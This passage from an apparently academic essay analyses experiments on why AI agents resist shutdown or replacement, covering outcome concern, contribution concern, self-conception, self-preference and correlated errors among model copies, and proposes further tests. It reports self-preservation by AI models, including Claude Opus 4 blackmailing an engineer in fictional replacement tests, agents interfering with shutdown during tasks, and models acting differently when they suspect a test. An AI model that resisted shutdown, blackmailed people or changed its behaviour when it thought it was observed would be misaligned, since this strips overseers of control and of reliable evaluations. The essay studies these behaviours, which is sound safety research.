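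In the third row, one sentence about a better successor did not reliably change what agents did. This seems to count against outcome concern, which should have made them much readier to leave, but it doesn't show that they ignored the successor. Zhang and colleagues changed only one condition at a time, so an agent could have read both that a better successor was available and that the work would probably fail without that agent. The margin of error also allows for a reduction of up to 9 points.

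Restricting the agent instead of deleting it had the largest effect. The share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Agents' explanations may not reveal their real motives, but the two kinds of resistance responded to different changes.

### A successor with the same goals

An agent may resist a more capable successor because it expects the successor to pursue different goals. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test that removed this reason. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it. It also learned something embarrassing about the engineer in charge of the replacement. Even when the emails stated that the successor was more capable and shared the model's values, Claude Opus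 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

The model used blackmail more often when the emails implied that the successor had different values, as one would expect if it cared what the successor would do. That concern doesn't explain the 84% rate, because on the stated facts the company would have been better off with the new system. In a later study by Lynch and colleagues, most models still used blackmail when told that the successor had exactly the same goals. Some models doubted this, and one reason they gave was that they couldn't verify it. A model with that doubt may still be acting out of concern for the outcome.

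Anthropic also designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often it would resist an ordinary upgrade. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests.

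In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), five open-weight models were asked directly whether they approved of being shut down in favor of an equally able substitute. They approved 47% of the time when the substitute was an identical copy and 58% of the time when it was an unrelated model. When the substitute is no better than the original, concern for outcomes gives a model no reason to prefer either answer.

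### Unclear instructions

Some resistance to shutdown may come from conflicting instructions. In one experiment, models solving a set of math problems learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down, and some interfered with the shutdown. Critics pointed out that the models had also been told to finish the problems. When the critics reran the experiment and made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, even when a newer model was going to replace them.

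According to Zhang and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues found that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced interference in most models without eliminating it. Still, the critics' result shows that models can resist shutdown because they are trying to do what someone asked. If researchers could observe that motive directly, it would probably look like duty or concern for the outcome.

A model may also ignore a shutdown order because it can't verify the sender and is guarding against an intruder. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorized operator. On the benchmark where resistance was most common, the models failed to stop in 3.6% of cases. Without the check, Claude Fable 5's rate on that benchmark rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's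 from 12% to 48%.

The models were most likely to stop when told that the team had canceled the task and wouldn't use their changes. In recorded conversations with real developers, they failed to stop in 0.3% of these cases, compared with 2.7% when simply told to stop. Canceling a task removes both the outcome and the chance to contribute to it, but a model that wanted to keep running would still have as much reason to resist. The low rate therefore suggests that most of the resistance was about the work. Concern for the outcome, concern for the model's own contribution, or a habit of finishing tasks could explain that resistance. In some of the other cases, models wrote that they were nearly finished, which is consistent with all three explanations.

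### Playing a part and suspecting a test

Migliarini and colleagues' prompts encourage a model to play a role. Some introduce it as a "challenger chatbot" or tell it to speak in the first person about its scores, and one asks whether the company should "fight to retain" the old system. Language models were trained on many job applications and defenses of existing systems, so they may write what an applicant or incumbent is expected to write. A debater assigned to argue each side in turn would also score 100% for self-preservation without wanting either side to win.

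The effect of instructions fits this explanation. With a prompt instructing the model to willingly accept replacement by a superior model, gpt-oss-20b's self-preservation rate fell from 55% to 12%. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's fell from 77% to 32%, which is still high given such a direct instruction. Migliarini and colleagues see the remainder as a sign that the bias is robust, but a model's assigned role could also affect its answers more than one added sentence does.

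Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent with tools can do real damage while acting out a character that wants to survive. Whether the agent is playing a part still matters for working out what it wants, and their benchmark offers one way to check. An agent that resists only because a story calls for it should respond more to the drama of the story than to practical details such as whether someone else can do the work. However, exaggerating the consequences into a disaster made agents slightly less likely to block the outcome.

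Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Zhang and colleagues report that Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. Suspicion may have made the model behave better, or the model may have been more likely to call the situation a test when it had already decided not to blackmail.

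In other experiments, suspicion of being tested made less difference. Telling models that they were in an evaluation lowered Qwen3-30B-Thinking's self-preservation rate from 33% to 20%, but the rates for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose slightly. Migliarini and colleagues also altered a Llama model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, and its self-preservation rate hardly changed (56.7% to 56.2%). In SurvAIval, Kimi K3's private reasoning described the situation as a probable test in 95% of episodes, but the model still showed self-preservation in 29%.

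A model that suspects a test and resists anyway is still hard to interpret. It may have a motive strong enough to show under observation, or it may think that nothing real is at stake and that the researchers want an interesting story. Biyani and colleagues reduced the problem by using recorded conversations with real developers. Before the shutdown request, outside judge models put the average probability that these were evaluations at 43%, compared with more than 90% for benchmark tasks. After the judges saw the request and the model's response, the figure rose to 79%, so the request itself may do much to reveal the test.

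### Wanting to continue and wanting to contribute

In most of these experiments, the agent either keeps both its work and its existence or loses both. Researchers could separate the two by offering the agent two choices about a project that its successor would do better. In the first, the agent can do the project and then be deleted, or keep running without further work while the successor does it. In the second, the agent can accept deletion and have the successor do the project, or keep running without work while a weaker system does it.

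| What the agent wants | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A good result | The successor does the project | The successor does the project |
| To keep running | The successor does the project | The weaker system does the project |
| To take part | The agent does the project | No preference |

In the first choice, an agent that believes the successor would do better would do the project itself only if it wanted to take part. The second choice separates an agent that wants a good result from one that wants to keep running.

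An agent might also do the project itself because it thinks any worker should be allowed to finish what it started. As in the handoff test, the researchers could check for this by having the same model choose on behalf of an unrelated agent.

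## What counts as an AI system's own contribution when it can be copied

The tests so far depend on the agent and its helper being different parties. Suppose a developer starts two copies of one model, A and B, and asks both to fix the same bug. B finishes first, the developer installs its fix, and A stops without having changed anything. If "A" means this particular run of the program, A contributed nothing. If "A" means the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, then A produced the fix, because both copies use the same weights.

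An agent that cares only about the outcome can ignore this question, because the bug is gone either way. For an agent with contribution concern, the answer changes what a handoff test measures. Suppose success is worth V to the agent and having a part in it adds w. When a helper succeeds, the agent gets a fraction s of w, where s is 1 if it regards the helper as itself and 0 if it regards the helper as someone else. If handoffs are free and its beliefs are accurate, it hands a task over when

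p_helper × (V + sw) ≥ p_self × (V + w)

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and the extra value it places on succeeding itself (w) is a tenth of the value it places on the task being done (V). It will hand the task to a stranger only if the stranger succeeds at least 66% of the time. If it half identifies with the helper, the threshold falls to about 63%. For a copy that it regards as itself, the threshold is 60%, the same as for an agent with no concern for its own contribution. A researcher who used only such copies as helpers would therefore fail to detect that concern.

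Even an agent's "own record" is ambiguous. In the handoff test proposed earlier, the agent learns how often it was right in 100 previous attempts at a question. Each attempt took place in a separate conversation, so an agent that identifies only with its current run would not count any of them as its own.

### What "I" could refer to

Hao and Ho define five *self-conceptions*, or things that a model's "I" could refer to. The running process is the model at work on one conversation, and the family includes all earlier and later versions in the same series. The goal is the result the model is working toward, and its preferences are its stable dispositions. Each self-conception implies a different answer to whether another system's success is the agent's own:

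| "I" refers to | An exact copy succeeds | A retrained version succeeds | An unrelated model with the same goal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mine | Not mine | Not mine |
| The running process | Not mine | Not mine | Not mine |
| The model family | Mine | Mine | Not mine |
| The goal | Mine | Mine, if it kept the goal | Mine |
| The preferences | Mine | Mine, if it kept the preferences | Mine only if it shares the preferences |

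Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarize his argument in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one set of beliefs and desires. He rejects the hardware because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states, and each server handles many conversations at once.

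Chalmers prefers what he calls a *thread*. In the definition quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a thread is a series of steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread can continue even if a different model takes over. This is a problem for handoff tests that give the helper the agent's full record of the work. A helper that takes over the whole conversation continues the same thread, so an agent that identified with the thread would not see the handoff as giving the task to someone else.

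Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about whether an individual survives a change of model. They favor identifying the individual with one model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware, so a new model means a new individual. They argue that a running model carries forward much more than the text of the conversation. For example, when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the first hundred words or word fragments, it draws on 64,000 separate internal connections to them. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that only the transcript and the abstract similarity of the weights persist from one step to the next, and that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

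These philosophers disagree about what the system is. A test of contribution concern depends on what the agent treats as itself when it makes choices, which may be something else. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues argue that changing what a model treats as itself can affect its behavior as much as changing its goals. According to Hao and Ho, Douglas and colleagues gave models different self-conceptions through system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They then measured the effect on a misbehavior test and on which identities the models said they preferred. Their candidates for the self also included the character a model plays, the model together with the software around it, and a collective of models.

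### Training models to identify with something

Hao and Ho instead trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, one version for each self-conception. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was, what counted as the same individual and when it would end. For example, one version learned that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. Another model checked that the material expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

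Hao and Ho then gave these versions the replacement question that the untrained models had answered. Each version had to approve or decline being shut down, with its weights deleted, in favor of an identical deployment or an unrelated model. Hao and Ho separately asked whether an identical deployment was "you, or a different individual."

| Self-conception | Called an identical deployment "me" | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
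|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The training almost determined the answers in the first column, but it did not cover whether to approve a substitute. Versions that identified with something a copy would preserve usually accepted the copy and were much less willing to accept a stranger. Versions that identified with the running process rejected both, as expected if either plan would end them. The family versions' 39% is low because many of their answers described the two deployments as parts of one lineage, and Hao and Ho counted those answers as "no."

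The untrained models differed widely from their averages. Gemma approved both substitutes every time, while Muse approved the identical one in 16% of its decisions and the unrelated one in 93%. Untrained gpt-oss made a decision in only 31% of its responses, and every decision was to decline. Without gpt-oss, the averages would be 59% and 73%. Researchers therefore can't assume that untrained models share a default self-conception.

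In another test, the maintainer proposed ending only one thing, such as the weights or the running process, and keeping the rest. Hao and Ho report that when the change would end what a version identified with, rejections rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. But their figures for individual models average out to increases of 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the family, with no change for the goal and a slight decrease for preferences. Rejections rose in both sets of figures for weights, the running process and the family, but the results for preferences and the goal are doubtful.

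Like most earlier experiments on replacement, the replacement question does not separate concern for one's own contribution from a desire to survive. A version that approved a copy as its replacement but rejected an unrelated system might have wanted to survive in some form, or to have done the work in some form.

Hao and Ho also tested what goal models would give a successor. Versions that identified with their goal passed it on in 98% of responses. Hao and Ho interpret such choices as the model trying to continue itself. However, they also had three of the models configure a successor for an unrelated deployment. The goal-identified version of gpt-oss kept the existing goal in 94% of responses for its own successor and 96% for the unrelated one. For Muse's goal-identified version, the corresponding rates were 96% and 83%. Much of what looks like self-continuation may therefore reflect a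 general belief that successors should keep their predecessors' goals.

The study is also limited because each model chose among fixed options in a hypothetical situation and couldn't act on its choice. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary with a different random starting point. The versions may also have learned to speak as a character who is a weight file, and people writing such a character would probably have it object to deletion.

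A sixth version learned to regard its tools as part of itself. Such an agent could let a web search or a calculator do most of a task and still consider the work its own. A test that let it hand off work only to tools would therefore fail to detect its concern for its own contribution.

### When anyone with the same goal is "me"

Self-conception causes the most trouble for these tests when an agent identifies with its goal. Such an agent counts any helper that pursues the goal as itself, so s is always 1. The agent in the opening example would then give way at 60% to a copy, a rival company's model or a person, just as an agent that cared only about the outcome would. Better measurements of skill and cost would not separate the two motives, because both lead to the same choice whenever the helper shares the goal.

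Hao and Ho did not test whether goal-identified versions of the model would regard an unrelated system as themselves if it shared their goal. Their unrelated substitute had a different goal, so even these versions had no reason to regard it as themselves. They still approved it 52% of the time, more often than any other trained version did.

The two motives do come apart when nobody pursues the goal and the good result happens anyway, as when luck canceled the electric shocks in Batson's experiment. Suppose a scheduled software update has a 65% chance of removing a bug as a side effect, while another agent would have a 60% chance of fixing it on purpose. Only one of the two can go ahead. An agent that cares only about the outcome chooses the update. A goal-identified agent that wants a part in the result chooses the other agent if

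0.60 × (V + w) > 0.65 × V

which is true when w is more than a twelfth of V. The agent might also choose this way because it distrusts side effects. Researchers could check by giving it the same choice about a bug that only another team has the goal of fixing.

### Telling a model who it is

A model's self-conception may also depend on a single line in its instructions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found this by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o nearly always put its own name with the pleasant words. The preference vanished when the researchers used the interface for software developers.

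The website's instructions identified the model as ChatGPT, while the developer interface included no such statement. Lehr and colleagues added one line giving the model an identity. GPT-4o sorted 94% of the words in GPT's favor over Gemini when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% when told it was Gemini. The line also influenced Gemini 2.0 Flash, though less consistently. Both models favored an invented model called Kingo when told they were Kingo.

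The line also affected practical judgments. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot that ran on either GPT or Gemini:

| | GPT-powered chatbot | Gemini-powered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Told that it is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Lehr and colleagues argue that neither exposure to a name nor role-play explains these results. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not make it favor GPT, and telling it to be neutral and unbiased changed little. The second check is weaker because a model playing the part of Gemini can follow an instruction to be neutral as a company spokesperson would, and still speak well of Gemini. The models also gave up nothing by favoring their supposed selves, so the study does not show that they would accept a worse result in order to contribute to it.

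In Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements, judges favored their own selections only when these were labeled as theirs, even though a simple program that compared selections could identify which of the ten models had made a given selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Identity cues may therefore cause the preference some models show for helpers and successors from their own company. Researchers can also use these cues to change which identity an agent treats as its own while keeping its skills and the task the same, which is impossible with people.

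### Copies think alike

A model may also treat a copy differently because it can predict what the copy will do. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round game. Each player received 10 points per round and could put any of them into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, but in this experiment its partner was always a different model.

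When both players were instructed to maximize their own points, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave about 3 points more per round when told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, being told this lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points and Claude's by 0.4. These differences shrank to about half a point or less when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking the models to explain their reasoning.

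Expected returns could explain why the selfish players gave more, even if they don't see the other player as "me." A point in the pool returns 0.8 points to the player who gave it. But if the other player is a copy that will make the same choice, giving one more point means that both give one more, and each gets back 1.6 points. A player that expects this should give everything, however little it cares about the other.

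It can be reasonable to expect copies of a model to make the same choice. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how often two separate runs of one model choose the same action in games where one player's ideal strategy is to pick between two actions at random. Two players using that strategy would agree half the time. When the models reasoned step by step without a random-number tool, the runs agreed at least 83% of the time, with one exception across the models and games.

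Copies also make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. When the errors in N answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth only as much as

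N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty with the correlation between different models are worth about 1.7. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

An agent that overlooks how often its copies share its errors can seem attached to its own side. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a copy agrees with it. If their errors were independent, the agreement would raise its chance of being right to 69%. If the copy nearly always repeats its answer, the chance stays near 60%. An agent that assumes independence will reject a different answer from a stranger who is right 65% of the time, because it has counted the same evidence twice.

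Other models in the same family may also share errors, but the evidence is mixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish error correlations within families from those between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same basic design were more likely to agree when both were wrong. When two Llama models, one probably built from the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. A successor built from the current model could be just as poor a check on the current model's work.

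Some models also overrate answers from other models in their family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to answers from their own families even after the researchers accounted for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This may be because a judge prefers wording like its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how to check this by recording how probable the judge finds each answer's wording and seeing whether controlling for this changes its preference for its family.

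### A test with four helpers

Researchers could test which systems an agent treats as itself by offering it an exact copy, a sibling, a successor and an unrelated model as helpers in separate trials. As in the earlier handoff test, the agent would choose whose answer counts before seeing any answers. It would know that the helper had answered that question correctly exactly as often as it had. Because only one answer would count, the agent could not mistake a copy's agreement for independent evidence.

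A copy can't be better than the agent without some extra advantage, so the researchers would need to vary something other than skill. They could pay a charity $100 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of x if the correct answer came from the helper. Because both are equally likely to be right, the agent chooses the helper when

x ≥ (1 − s)w

An agent that cares only about the outcome accepts any bonus above zero. The table shows the bonus that an agent would require if having a part in the result were worth $10 to it:

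| "I" refers to | Copy | Sibling | Successor | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running process | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| The weights | $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| The model family | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| The goal | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that identifies with its preferences would require less from helpers whose preferences it believes are closer to its own. The last row is the same as for outcome concern, so an agent with this pattern would also have to be given the software update test.

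The first row is also ambiguous, so the model should make these choices for an unrelated agent too, as in the earlier handoff test. If it still requires larger bonuses for helpers outside that agent's family, it probably has a general belief about product families, like the one that seems to have guided the choice of successors' goals.

In half of the trials, the researchers could tell the agent that it is the unrelated model, which would swap the roles of the copy and the stranger. If the agent then required no bonus for the model it had been told it was, but required $10 for a true copy, the prompt rather than its weights would determine what it treats as its own.

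In separate conversations, the researchers would also ask the agent whether a copy is "you." Nearly all untrained models in Hao and Ho's study said no, which fits the first row of the table. But such a model might still require $10 more to give way to a stranger than to a copy, and show no such difference when choosing for another agent. If so, its choices would be better evidence of what it treats as itself than its answer would be.
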